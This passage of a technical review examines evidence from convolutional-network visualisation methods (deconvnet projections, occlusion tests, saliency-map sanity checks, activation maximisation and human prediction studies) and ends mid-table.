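An untrained network has exactly the same receptive fields as a trained one. A layer 2 unit covers about an eighth of the width of a 224-pixel-wide picture, so it could not show a whole face unless the face was tiny. The absence of faces in layer 2 is therefore not evidence about learning. A layer 4 unit has a receptive field of 107 pixels, which leaves room for a face but doesn't require one, so the faces that appear there are evidence of learning.

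These widths are upper limits. A pixel in the middle of a receptive field can affect the unit by many more routes through the network than a pixel at the edge. With two layers of filters three pixels wide, for example, the five pixels in a row have 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 routes to the top unit. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) showed that, under simplifying assumptions, influence falls off from the centre roughly like a bell curve. For n similar layers, the width of this curve grows with √n while the full receptive field grows with n, so the region that matters becomes a smaller fraction of the field as layers are added. The paper also found that this region grows during training.

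Zhou and colleagues measured the region directly. They took the images that activated a unit most strongly, covered part of each with an 11 × 11 pixel patch in about 5,000 positions, and recorded how much the activation changed each time. They did this for two networks with AlexNet's design, one trained on objects and the other on scenes. All widths are in pixels.

| Layer | Calculated width | Measured, object network | Measured, scene network |
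|---|---|---|---|
| 1, after pooling | 19 | 17.9 | 17.8 |
| 2, after pooling | 67 | 36.7 | 37.4 |
| 3 | 99 | 51.1 | 52.1 |
| 4 | 131 | 60.4 | 60.0 |
| 5, after pooling | 195 | 70.3 | 72.0 |

The measured widths are nearly the same in both networks, although the training images and labels were different, but their deeper units respond to different kinds of image. Zhou and colleagues ran about 200,000 images through both networks, half centred on objects and half showing scenes, and found the 100 that most strongly activated each layer. In layer 2, 55% of these were object images for the object network and 47% for the scene network. In layer 7 the figures were 78% and 24%, and the difference was already large in layer 4.

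The labels people gave to single units support the same conclusion. The object network had more units that responded to parts of objects, especially around layer 4, while the scene network had more that responded to whole objects. So the dog faces and birds' legs that Zeiler and Fergus found in layer 4 are partly due to ImageNet, whose classes include many dog breeds and bird species. Training the same architecture on different labels would produce different pictures at that layer.

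### When the features appeared during training

To see how features develop, Zeiler and Fergus projected each map's single strongest activation, over all training images, at eight points between epoch 1 and epoch 64. (An epoch is one pass through the training images.) The lower layers settled within a few epochs, but the upper layers developed only after 40 to 50. Zeiler and Fergus took this as a reason to train until the network has fully converged.

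A single strongest activation is an unstable measure. The authors point out that the picture changes abruptly when a different image produces the strongest activation, even if the filter has barely changed. The picture can also stay the same while the map's weaker responses change a great deal.

In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) studied whole layers instead. They recorded each layer's activations on the same images throughout training, found the best linear alignment with the layer's final activations, and calculated how closely the two correlated. In a convnet and a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, layers near the input generally settled first, although the very top layers were an exception. They then froze the layers one by one from the bottom up during training, which saved computation and slightly improved accuracy on new images.

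It is less clear why the lower layers settle first. They may have reached a good solution, or they may have stopped receiving a useful gradient as the loss shrank. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) notes that researchers have not determined which. Lower layers also don't settle quickly by every measure. In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (2026), the weights in the shallow layers of an 18-layer residual network kept changing direction sharply for a long period early in training. These layers were most resistant to image corruption early on and then lost some of that resistance, a change that a picture of the strongest activation could easily fail to show.

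The order in which layers stabilise may not carry over to vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and combine information from all of them at every layer. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, tracked features in the vector that such a network uses to summarise the image, and found that deeper layers stabilised earlier and more strongly than shallow ones. *IRIS* (2026) measured how selectively units in a large vision transformer respond to the orientation of edges, and found that early layers matured very early while later layers went on losing selectivity. The two studies used different networks and measured different things, so they do not directly contradict each other. Anyone who repeats the 2013 experiment on a newer architecture should measure the order again.

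### Shifting, scaling and rotating five images

In the preprint, Zeiler and Fergus also tested how much the activations change when an image is shifted, scaled or rotated. They altered five photographs by varying amounts and calculated the Euclidean distance between the activations for the original and altered images at layers 1 and 7. They also tracked the probability of the true class.

Small changes to the image had a dramatic effect in layer 1 and a milder one in layer 7, where the distance between the original and altered images' features grew almost in proportion to the shift or change of scale. The output was stable under shifting and scaling but generally not under rotation. The image of an entertainment centre was an exception, which the authors attributed to its rotational symmetry.

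Pooling accounts for some of the tolerance to shifts. Training probably accounts for more, since the network saw several crops and mirror images of each photograph but no deliberately rotated copies. The test cannot separate the two effects without an untrained network for comparison. It supports the observation that feature maps in higher layers respond to objects in varied positions, but only for five images.

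### Covering part of the image

The authors checked the pictures mainly with an occlusion test. They slid a grey square over a photograph and, at each position, recorded the probability of the correct class, the most probable class, and the total activation of the layer 5 map that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. If the projection shows what activates the map, covering that part of the photograph should reduce the map's activation.

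They report three photographs:

| Correct class | What the strongest layer 5 map responds to | What the correct class's probability depends on most |
|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | the dog's face | the dog's face |
| Car wheel | text on the car | the wheel |
| Afghan hound | people's faces | the dog |

Activation in the map dropped when the square covered the structure shown in the projection. In the Pomeranian image, the probability of the correct class also fell. When the square hid the dog's face but not its ball, the network's top prediction became "tennis ball".

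This test is good evidence because it shows what happens when the input changes, whereas a projection alone shows only what the backward pass returns. For these three photographs, the test shows that the region in the projection activates the feature map and that the classifier uses the object itself, not only its surroundings.

In the car and Afghan hound examples, the strongest map responds to something other than what determines the network's answer. This can happen because the classifier combines many maps, and a strong one may have little influence on the class in question. A projection of the strongest map is therefore a poor guide to why the network gave its answer.

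Three photographs cannot support Zeiler and Fergus's further claim that the test validates their other visualisations. The test used one of layer 5's 256 maps for each photograph, and none from layers 2 to 4. A large grey square can confirm where a structure is, but not the fine detail in the projection, such as the exact outline of an eye. Such a square is also unusual in a photograph, so it may itself cause some of the change. Later researchers tested the detail by altering the network's weights, and some of these methods did less well.

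### Do the same parts match across different dogs?

A convnet has no explicit step that matches one dog's left eye with another's. The preprint asks whether it does so implicitly. Zeiler and Fergus took five photographs of dogs facing the camera and covered the same part of the face in each. For image i and layer l, they calculated the change

ε_i = x_i − x̃_i,

where x_i is the layer's representation of the original image and x̃_i its representation of the covered one. They kept only the signs of the entries in ε_i and counted how often these differed between each pair of dogs. If the changes in four activations have the signs (+, 0, −, +) for one dog and (+, 0, +, +) for another, they differ in one entry out of four, a score of 0.25. A low score means that covering the part changes the representation in a similar way for every dog.

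| Covered part | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random part | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

In layer 5, the eyes and nose score lower than random parts, which the authors take as a sign of some correspondence. In layer 7, the scores differ little. The authors suggest that upper layers may do more to distinguish breeds.

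Five dogs make only ten pairs, and the ranges for the nose and random parts overlap. Position could also affect the scores, because layer 5 keeps a coarse grid of locations and the eyes of dogs facing the camera tend to be in similar places. If the random squares fell in different places from dog to dog, they would change different entries of the grid and score higher, even if the network matched no parts. That would also explain why the difference almost disappears in layer 7, which has no grid. A better control would have covered random parts at the same position in all five photographs. The published version omits both this test and the one with shifted and rotated images.

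*Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?* (Long, Zhang and Darrell, 2014) is a larger study that gives the idea better support. Long and colleagues used photographs from 20 classes in which people had marked points such as a cat's left eye. At each point they took the activations of the nearest units in one layer of a network almost identical to AlexNet, and trained a linear classifier to name the point. Average accuracy on new images was 20%, 47%, 54%, 56% and 54% for layers 1 to 5. SIFT, a hand-designed description of local edges, reached 51% at best. The classifier receives only the activations at a single location, so it cannot simply use the point's position in the picture. Layers 2 to 5 clearly contain information about which part is which, though the best layer's advantage over SIFT is small.

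### Using the pictures to repair AlexNet

Visualising AlexNet's first two layers also helped Zeiler and Fergus find two problems. The first-layer filters responded to very fine and very coarse patterns but to little in between. The second-layer pictures showed aliasing, the false patterns that arise when a grid samples fine detail too sparsely. AlexNet's first layer has a stride of 4, so it cannot faithfully represent stripes that repeat more often than every 8 pixels. These may show up as coarser stripes that are not in the image.

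They reduced the first-layer filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 and the stride from 4 to 2, which halved the finest spacing the layer could represent. The new filters were more distinct, fewer of them were "dead", and the aliasing disappeared from the second-layer pictures. During training, they also saw that a few first-layer filters had grown to dominate the rest, and they fixed this by scaling down any filter whose root-mean-square weight exceeded 0.1.

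For a single network, top-5 error on the validation images fell from 18.1% in their copy of AlexNet to 16.5% in the new design, and top-1 error fell from 40.5% to 38.4%. The pictures evidently led to a better network, but the improvement doesn't prove that the diagnosis was right. The new design also connects all the maps in layers 3 to 5, which AlexNet had split between two graphics cards, and its smaller stride gives the next layer more positions. The authors did not test each change separately.

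These scores are now out of date. Combining six networks reduced the test error to 14.8%, but Zeiler and Fergus acknowledge in the published version that the winner of the 2013 competition had already reached 11.7%. Yu and colleagues note that by 2014 the best convnets made about as many errors on this task as a trained person.

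## Testing whether a visualisation depends on what the network learned

For three photographs, the occlusion test confirmed that a projection marks the region that activates the feature map. It could not check the fine detail inside that region, which makes deconvnet pictures persuasive. Some of that detail may come directly from the photograph, because the backward pass reuses the pooling switches recorded from it.

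An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness by a fixed formula, with no training and no classes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared its output with the pictures that several methods made from a trained network, and those from guided backpropagation were among the most similar. A viewer who sees a bird's outline in such a picture could easily mistake it for an explanation of why the network recognised a bird.

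To find out where the detail comes from, one can change something that the picture ought to depend on and make the picture again. Researchers have tried four changes:

- start the backward pass from a different unit or class, with the same image
- replace the learned weights with random ones
- retrain the network on shuffled labels
- alter the image so slightly that a person sees no difference but the network's prediction changes

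If the picture stays the same, it is not evidence about whatever changed. Changing is only a minimum requirement, though, because a picture of pure noise may change too.

### Starting from a different unit

Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that a projection is computed from a starting signal, which selects the unit, and a record of the forward pass. The record contains the switches and, for saliency maps and guided backpropagation, the list of active ReLUs. Zeiler and Fergus took this record from images that strongly excite the unit, so a projection could look typical of the unit even if the starting signal had little effect.

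To separate the two, Mahendran and Vedaldi kept the record fixed and varied the starting signal. At both the last pooled layer and the class-score layer of AlexNet, they started from the most active unit, from another unit chosen at random, and from a random positive mixture of all the units. With all three methods, the pictures barely changed with the starting signal, especially those from the class scores. The size of the marked area differed between the two layers, but it followed the units' receptive fields, which depend on the architecture and not on the weights.

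The record evidently contains a lot of information about the image. Mahendran and Vedaldi trained networks to reconstruct photographs using different parts of it. The reconstruction error was 36% lower with the switches alone than with the list of active ReLUs alone, and adding that list to the switches lowered it by a further 15%. They compare this to a property of the Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves, each with a strength and a position. An image rebuilt with the original positions but random strengths still shows the original edges. Switches likewise record where filters responded, but not how strongly.

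They also used the methods to outline the main object in 4,276 ImageNet photographs. They started each method from the highest class score and passed its picture to a standard segmentation program. With AlexNet, the average overlap between the result and the true outline (intersection over union) was 57% for saliency maps, 56% for guided backpropagation's rule and 48% for the deconvnet. A fixed blob that ignored the photograph scored 46%. A deconvnet picture that starts from a class score therefore helps little even in finding the object, although it shows the object's edges clearly.

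### Why a random network can redraw its input

Nie and colleagues explain these results by analysing what each method produces when the network has learned nothing. Their simplest network has one convolutional layer of N filters, a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that computes the class scores. They call this a three-layer network because they count the input as a layer. Each weight is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation c.

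At a given position in the image, let y be the patch of pixels, wᵢ the weights of filter i, and vᵢ the weight that connects this filter's unit to the chosen class score. The backward pass places a weighted sum of the filters over the patch. The three methods differ in which filters they include and how they weight them.

| Method | Filters included | Weight on filter i | Average of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
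| Saliency map | those with wᵢ · y > 0 | vᵢ, positive or negative | zero |
| Deconvnet | all | vᵢ if positive, otherwise 0 | zero |
| Guided backpropagation | those with wᵢ · y > 0 | vᵢ if positive, otherwise 0 | proportional to the patch y |

An example with a two-pixel patch and eight filters shows why. The filters are arrows of length 1 in eight evenly spaced directions, starting with (1, 0), and the patch is (2, 1). Four arrows have a positive dot product with the patch: (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7), (0, 1) and (0.7, −0.7). If they all have the same positive weight, as they could in guided backpropagation, their weighted sum is a multiple of (2.4, 1). This is close to the direction of the patch because the arrows' components perpendicular to it mostly cancel.

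With equal weights, the deconvnet adds all eight arrows and gets zero. The saliency map uses the same four arrows as guided backpropagation, but about half of their weights are negative, so they also cancel on average. In a real random network, the arrows don't cancel completely, and the remainder is noise.

With many filters, the sum comes close to N times the average of one term. The weights of the two layers are independent, so the average of their product equals the product of their averages. For guided backpropagation, the average weight from above is c/√(2π). The average filter, with excluded filters counted as zero, is c/√(2π) times y/‖y‖, the patch scaled to length 1. The sum is therefore approximately

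N × (c² / 2π) × y/‖y‖.

Adding up the overlapping patches gives roughly the whole image. The match isn't exact because each patch appears at the same strength, however faint it was in the photograph. Nie and colleagues recover the image itself only by assuming that all patches have equal length. The formula doesn't depend on the chosen class, so the picture is the same for every class.

The number of filters required grows in proportion to p/ε², where p is the number of weights in a filter and ε is the acceptable error. Ignoring constants, a layer with 3 × 3 × 3 filters would need about 2,700 of them for an error of 0.1. In a fully connected network, each "filter" covers the whole image, so p is 150,528 and the layer would need about 15 million.

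Experiments confirmed that small filters matter. Guided backpropagation reproduced a photograph of a cat when applied to a convnet with 256 filters and random weights, but produced only noise when applied to a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units. Even with a smaller image and 70,000 hidden units, the fully connected network did worse than a convnet with 64 filters.

### How max pooling helps the deconvnet

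In this simple network, the deconvnet produces noise because it includes filters whether or not they responded to the patch. Adding max pooling after the ReLU largely solves this. The switches usually point to active units, so they make nearly the same selection as guided backpropagation, and the image reappears. Nie and colleagues saw this when they added a pooling layer to the random network.

The selection is imperfect because pooling picks a unit even when every unit in the window is inactive. If the signs in a window of nine were independent, all nine would be inactive once in 512 windows. Neighbouring patches are similar, so this happens more often in practice. Pooling also leaves out active units that are not the maximum. Nie and colleagues suggest that these mismatches may cause the texture-like patterns in deconvnet pictures.

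To extend the result to deep networks, they argue that the signal is still roughly a set of independent random numbers when it reaches the first layer. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, object that the numbers are no longer independent, because the higher layers have pulled the signal towards their own activations. They prove that if the filters are at right angles to one another and equally long, a signal that matches a layer's activations gives a picture at least as close to the input as a random signal does. In their account, the extra layers help the image reappear.

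Zheng and colleagues also show that the weights need not be Gaussian, as long as no direction is more likely than another. In a random VGG-16, a 16-layer network, weights drawn evenly from a ring recovered the image about as well as Gaussian weights. Drawing each weight evenly between −1 and 1, which makes some directions more likely, worked much less well. They tested guided backpropagation and several related methods, but not the deconvnet.

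### What changes when the network is trained

Nie and colleagues then compared VGG-16 with random weights and with trained weights. With random weights, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation both reproduced the cat in fine detail, while the saliency map was noise. With trained weights, the first two methods reproduced only some patches of the photograph.

To measure dependence on the class, they took 10,000 ImageNet test images, visualised each one for two randomly chosen classes, and calculated the Euclidean distance between the two pictures. The average distance was much larger for saliency maps than for the deconvnet or guided backpropagation, in both the random and the trained network. In the trained network, it was slightly larger for the deconvnet than for guided backpropagation. The random network's saliency maps changed with the class although the network had learned nothing about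 any class, so such a change does not show that a visualisation depends on what the network learned.

Nie and colleagues cite Mahendran and Vedaldi for the observation that saliency maps depend strongly on the class, but Mahendran and Vedaldi reported the opposite. The disagreement probably comes from how the two groups compared the maps. Mahendran and Vedaldi judged them by eye, and two speckled maps centred on the same object look alike even if they differ at almost every pixel. Measuring the distance between pixel values would pick up those differences.

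Nie and colleagues instead changed the prediction, by altering a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the trained network classified it as "busby", a tall fur hat. The saliency map changed a great deal, but the deconvnet and guided backpropagation pictures stayed almost the same. This is what we would expect if those two methods mainly redraw the image, which had barely changed. However, this is only one image, and the published comparison changes both the image and the class whose score is used, because each picture starts from the highest class score, which belongs to a different class after the alteration.

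The most informative experiment applied guided backpropagation to partly trained networks. Nie and colleagues loaded the trained weights up to a certain layer and left the later layers random. As they added trained convolutional layers, more patches of the photograph disappeared from the visualisation. Once all the convolutional layers were trained, the visualisation looked almost the same whether the fully connected layers were trained or random, even though those layers combine features into a decision about the class.

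They also randomised one layer of the trained network at a time. With a random first layer, the picture was blurred and kept much of the background. With a random middle layer, it was sharp but still kept much of the background. With a random layer near the end of the convolutional stack, it was sharp and the background was gone, much as in the fully trained network. Guided backpropagation pictures therefore do depend on learned weights, mostly those in the earlier convolutional layers.

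Direct comparisons of pictures show that the class makes little difference in a trained network, but the explanation for this is much less well supported. Nie and colleagues compared two units in the first fully connected layer and found that their weights had almost identical histograms. They concluded that any two units in this layer would give nearly the same picture. But a histogram ignores which input each weight belongs to. A unit with weights 3 and −1 on two inputs has the same histogram as one with weights −1 and 3, yet the two respond to different things.

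### Randomising the layers one by one

Adebayo and colleagues turned weight randomisation into a standard test. They replaced the learned weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet network, with random ones in 17 stages, from the output down to the input, and made a new picture at each stage. The saliency map changed as soon as the top layers were random. The guided backpropagation pictures did not appear to change at any stage. They did not test the deconvnet.

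Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that part of this result came from a bug in the 2018 code, which kept the guided backpropagation pictures the same even when the early layers were randomised. The finding about later layers still held, as their own guided backpropagation pictures stayed identical after they randomised VGG-16's last layer, which computes the class scores. They found that the deconvnet's pictures were also independent of the weights in later layers.

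A further test by Sixt and colleagues randomises the signal instead of the weights. They put two unrelated random signals into the last layer, sent each back through the network, and measured the cosine of the angle between them along the way. A cosine of 1 means that the signals point in the same direction and differ only in strength, so the pictures look the same. For the deconvnet, guided backpropagation and several related methods, the cosine reached at least 0.99, so the signal that arrived at the pixels kept almost no information about the starting signal.

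They prove why this must happen for some of these methods, including one widely used version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes back only positive contributions. Each layer then multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries, and repeating this brings the directions of all signals closer together. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the perpendicular signals (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (2, 1) and (1, 2), which have a cosine of 0.8. A second multiplication gives (5, 4) and (4, 5), with a cosine of 0.98, and a third gives (14, 13) and (13, 14), with a cosine above 0.99.

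The theorem does not cover the deconvnet, because its transposed filters contain negative weights. The evidence that the deconvnet converges is the experiment and the analysis by Nie and colleagues. Sixt and colleagues suggest that people had not noticed the problem earlier because nobody knows what the correct picture should look like, and because most ImageNet photographs contain objects of only one class. A method that marks whatever object is present will then appear to have found the right one.

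In their label test, Adebayo and colleagues trained one network on the true labels and another on shuffled labels until each classified more than 95% of its training images correctly. The second network had memorised its labels and could only guess on new images. On handwritten digits, guided backpropagation produced different pictures for the two networks, but the second network's picture of a zero still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. Someone who saw only that picture would have no reason to suspect that the network had been trained on shuffled labels.

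Results also depend on how one compares the pictures. Some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values, so the photograph remains visible whatever the gradient is. For these methods, when Adebayo and colleagues compared absolute values, pictures from trained and partly randomised networks remained similar. When they kept the signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The test should therefore compare signed values as well as the displayed images.

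Even a true gradient can trace edges without any learning. Adebayo and colleagues describe a network that applies one random 3 × 3 filter, then a ReLU, and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. In a uniform area these units are all in the same state, so the gradient is constant. Near an edge the states differ, so the gradient changes and the edge becomes visible.

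### What failing these tests means

Later work has mostly confirmed the split between methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reran the tests and found that every method that leaves gradients unmodified was sensitive to random weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used the layer-by-layer test to check a new image classifier design. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still gives guided backpropagation as its example of a method that fails such checks.

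But the result depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images of several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object in the trained network and gave a visibly different visualisation in a random one, so it passed the test. This is consistent with the results from the partly trained networks. If the task leads the convolutional layers to discard a large part of the image, that part disappears from the visualisation. There is much less to discard when a single object fills the frame, so the trained and random networks give similar results.

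Zheng and colleagues also dispute that a picture is insensitive to the weights just because randomising them changes it little. When they removed most of the weights in the top layers instead of randomising them, much of the picture's content disappeared. In their view, random weights preserve the picture because they spread evenly in all directions, as the averaging argument requires. A failed randomisation test therefore shows only that the picture looks similar with learned or random weights in those layers, not that the weights have no effect on it.

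They propose reading the pictures as showing which information reaches the network's decision, rather than as a score for each pixel. For example, when they applied guided backpropagation in a trained VGG-16 to a photograph of a bird, the resulting picture lacked the colours and the surrounding branches. They then restarted the backward pass from the full activations of a middle layer and found that the colour had been lost in the lower layers and the branches in the higher ones.

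They also fed guided backpropagation pictures back into a network trained on CIFAR-10 as input. When the network's decision stayed much the same, its original prediction was more likely to have been correct. The pictures can evidently contain something useful about a decision, even though they barely change when a different class is chosen.

### How far this applies to the 2013 pictures

Most of these tests started from class scores, whereas Zeiler and Fergus started from single units in convolutional layers. Simonyan and colleagues had already noted this as the main difference between the deconvnet pictures and their own saliency maps. A signal traced back from a class score passes through every layer and can reach the whole image, while one from a unit in layer 2 passes through two layers and reaches a region 27 pixels wide.

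The problem does not arise in layer 1. Projecting a layer 1 unit returns its own filter multiplied by its activation, so the picture depends entirely on the learned weights and changes completely with the unit. The averaging that recovers the image needs sums over many filters, which begin only at layer 2. For layer 5, Mahendran and Vedaldi's results from AlexNet's last pooled layer are close to the original use, and the choice of unit made little visible difference there. None of these studies ran the same test on layers 2 to 4, so how specific those pictures are to their units is unknown.

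Zeiler and Fergus also compared nine images for each feature map, which makes their grids more reliable than any single projection. But whatever the nine projections have in common comes from the choice of images, and would be just as visible in the image patches. The projections add information only if they remove parts of the patches that don't affect the unit's activation.

The projections do seem to remove part of the input. In the grid whose patches share only a grassy background, they left out the foreground objects, which a method that merely copied its input would have kept. The partly trained networks show that learned filters can remove patches in this way. It remains unclear whether the objects disappeared because this unit ignores them or because the layers below had already discarded them for every unit.

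For three photographs, the occlusion test supports the location of the marked region. A deconvnet picture is therefore reasonable evidence of where in an image a unit's support lies, weaker evidence of which structures there matter to that unit, and poor evidence of which features decide the class. Zeiler and Fergus claimed too much when they wrote that the projections implicitly show which parts of an image are discriminative, because the same picture can come from a network whose final layers are random.

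Two extra rows would make such a grid much easier to judge. The first would use the same nine images but start from a different unit at the same position in the layer. If grass appeared there too, the grid would show what the layer keeps rather than what the unit responds to. The second would project the same images through a network with the same architecture but random weights. Any detail that also appeared there could have come from the photograph and the architecture alone.

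## Choosing among other ways to show what a unit responds to

A deconvnet grid mixes what a unit responds to with edges that the pooling switches carry over from the photograph. Other methods avoid that mixture, but they are suited to different questions, and some add image content of their own.

### Photographs and patches

Showing the photographs that activate a unit most adds nothing artificial, but photographs cannot separate features that usually occur together. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) point out in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* that dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces. Nine photographs of dogs may therefore not show which of the two activates the unit.

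Cropping each photograph to the unit's receptive field removes some of the irrelevant content, especially in the lower layers, where receptive fields are small. A tighter crop requires measuring which part of the image affects the unit's activation, for example with an occlusion test. A unit that depends on context may respond only weakly to the crop, so it is worth running the crop back through the network and comparing the unit's activation with its activation on the full photograph.

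### Synthesising an image

When Erhan and colleagues introduced activation maximisation, the search for an image that strongly excites a unit, they restricted only the image's overall strength. Later versions usually add a regulariser, which in its simplest form is a penalty R(x) that is large for unnatural-looking images:

x* = argmax over x of [f(x) − λR(x)]

Here f(x) is the activation and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Each step of the search changes the image:

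x ← x + η ∂(f − λR)/∂x, where η is the step size.

The target f can be one unit, the average over a feature map, or a class score. For a class, the score before the softmax is the better target, because the probability after the softmax can rise just because other classes' scores fall. With two classes, for example, scores of 2 and 1 give the first class a probability of 73%, and scores of 2 and −4 give it 99.8%.

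Without a regulariser, the result usually looks like noise. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, attribute this to the gradient, which often has large components in very fine patterns. Natural images contain little of such patterns, but networks are sensitive to them. Researchers have several remedies:

- penalise differences between neighbouring pixels
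- shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, which favours patterns that survive these changes
- build the image from waves (a Fourier representation) and adjust the waves rather than the pixels
- fix the strength of each wave at its typical value in natural images, and adjust only the waves' positions

All of these regularisers add information that is not in the network. Suppose a unit computes 3x₁ + x₂ from two neighbouring pixels, and the image must have length 1. The best image is (0.95, 0.32), with an activation of 3.16, and it correctly shows that the left pixel matters three times as much. If we add the penalty λ(x₁ − x₂)² with a very large λ, the best image approaches (0.71, 0.71), a uniform patch. Its activation is 2.83, almost 90% of the maximum, but the picture no longer shows that the left pixel matters more. A high activation therefore does not prove that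 the regulariser left the picture's content unchanged. Repeating the search with a weaker or different regulariser is a better check.

Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, use no explicit regulariser. They start from a real photograph and take a few steps along a softened gradient. Their rule passes a fraction of the signal through each ReLU, rather than all or none of it, and the fraction grows smoothly with the ReLU's input. After ten steps towards the class "ostrich", photographs without ostriches had acquired necks, eyes and beaks. Without the softening, the method is the ordinary gradient for ReLUs and max pooling, so the softening is a choice that affects the picture. Their tests also cover class scores, not units in the middle layers.

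### Sampling natural-looking images

Instead of looking for one best image, we can ask how the whole population of natural images would change if it had to excite the unit more. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from the distribution of natural images, p(x), and look for the closest distribution whose average activation reaches a chosen level. The solution is

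q(x) = p(x) e^(βf(x)) / Z,

where a larger β favours images with higher activations, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. They contrast this with retrieving top photographs, which they model as a cut-off that keeps natural images above some activation and discards the rest.

To see the difference, suppose a unit's activation can only be 0, 1 or 2. The cut-off keeps activations of 1 or more, which average 1.1. Setting e^β = 11 gives the reweighted population the same average.

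| Activation | All photographs | After the cut-off | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0% | 29% |
| 1 | 9% | 90% | 32% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% | 39% |

Most images that pass the cut-off are only just above it, so raising the threshold from slightly below 1 to slightly above would remove 90% of them. Reweighting changes the population gradually. In a two-dimensional simulation with matched average activations, Zhou and colleagues found that reweighting also stayed closer to the original distribution than the cut-off did. At the highest activation level they tried, the total variation distance (0 for identical distributions, 1 for no overlap) was 0.51 for reweighting and 0.62 for the cut-off.

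Whether the cut-off is a fault depends on the question. Someone who wants only the strongest responses has good reason to use one, and 29% of the reweighted images in the example do not activate the unit at all. In practice, the method also needs a model of p(x). Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image step by step, and steer it towards higher activations. The diffusion model replaces a hand-made regulariser with one learned from photographs. If every sample has a grassy background, the grass may reflect what the generator tends to produce rather than what the unit responds to.

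### Which pictures help people predict a response?

If a picture explains a unit, someone who has seen it should be able to predict the unit's response to a new image. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, using feature maps from GoogLeNet (Inception V1), an ImageNet network. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a feature map and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The reference images were either photographs or synthetic images from a popular regularised method.

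Ten participants were 92% accurate with photographs and 82% accurate with synthetic images, where guessing would give 50%. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 participants, the accuracy gap was wider (91% against 72%). Experts did no better than laypeople, and feature maps hand-picked for clarity gave only slightly better results than randomly chosen ones.

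Photographs may have an unfair advantage when the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose is to explain how units behave on natural images. That is reasonable for a network that classifies photographs, but it does not show which pictures would best predict responses to unusual inputs.

Supporters of synthetic images also claim that these images isolate what causes an activation, while photographs also show things that merely accompany the cause. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this claim in 2021 with an occlusion task. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covering a different part, and were asked which copy activated the feature map more. The study had 50 online participants for each type of reference image.

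Accuracy was 60% without any reference images and about 67% with synthetic ones. Photographs, a mixture of both, and photographs blurred everywhere except in one important patch all gave 66% or 67%. Always choosing the copy whose main object was less covered, without using the feature map, scored 63%. Neither the claimed advantage of synthetic images in isolating causes nor any advantage for patches appeared. However, the squares covering the images had a fixed size and shape, so the task could not test fine distinctions, such as whether a unit responds to the pupil or the whole eye.

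Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the first task on 767 units from nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants. Participants were right around 80% of the time with photographs, and did better with them than with synthetic images in every network where both were tested. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. In most networks, a layer's depth did not reliably predict participants' accuracy, so the more recognisable objects in deeper layers do not make their units easier to predict.

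These scores depend heavily on the choice of test photographs. The standard task uses two photographs from opposite extremes of the unit's range. When the 2023 study instead took them from around the 99th percentile of activations, accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic images it was close to chance. Reference images from the very top of the range evidently give people little idea of how a unit responds to slightly less extreme photographs.

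### A flaw in the test, and a new measure

The two-choice task also lets people answer by elimination. If the least activating images all show corn, a participant can reject the test photograph with corn in it without knowing what the unit responds to. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured this effect by replacing the most activating images with images from the middle of the unit's activation range, which carry almost no information about its preference. Accuracy was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer called ViT-B/32, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

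This can change which network ranks higher. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%, but ViT-B/32 was about 26 points above its own baseline and ResNet-50 was 23 points above its own. The flaw probably does not explain why photographs worked better than synthetic images. When Borowski and colleagues showed only one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, scores were still higher with photographs (73%) than with synthetic images (about 65%).

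Colin and colleagues replaced the task with two others. Participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs and heatmaps of where a feature was active, then either clicked where they expected it to be active in a new photograph or described the feature in words. A click on an average location scores 50 and a click on the peak scores 100. The study covered six vision transformers and analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people.

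| Network | Training | Median click score |
|---|---|---|
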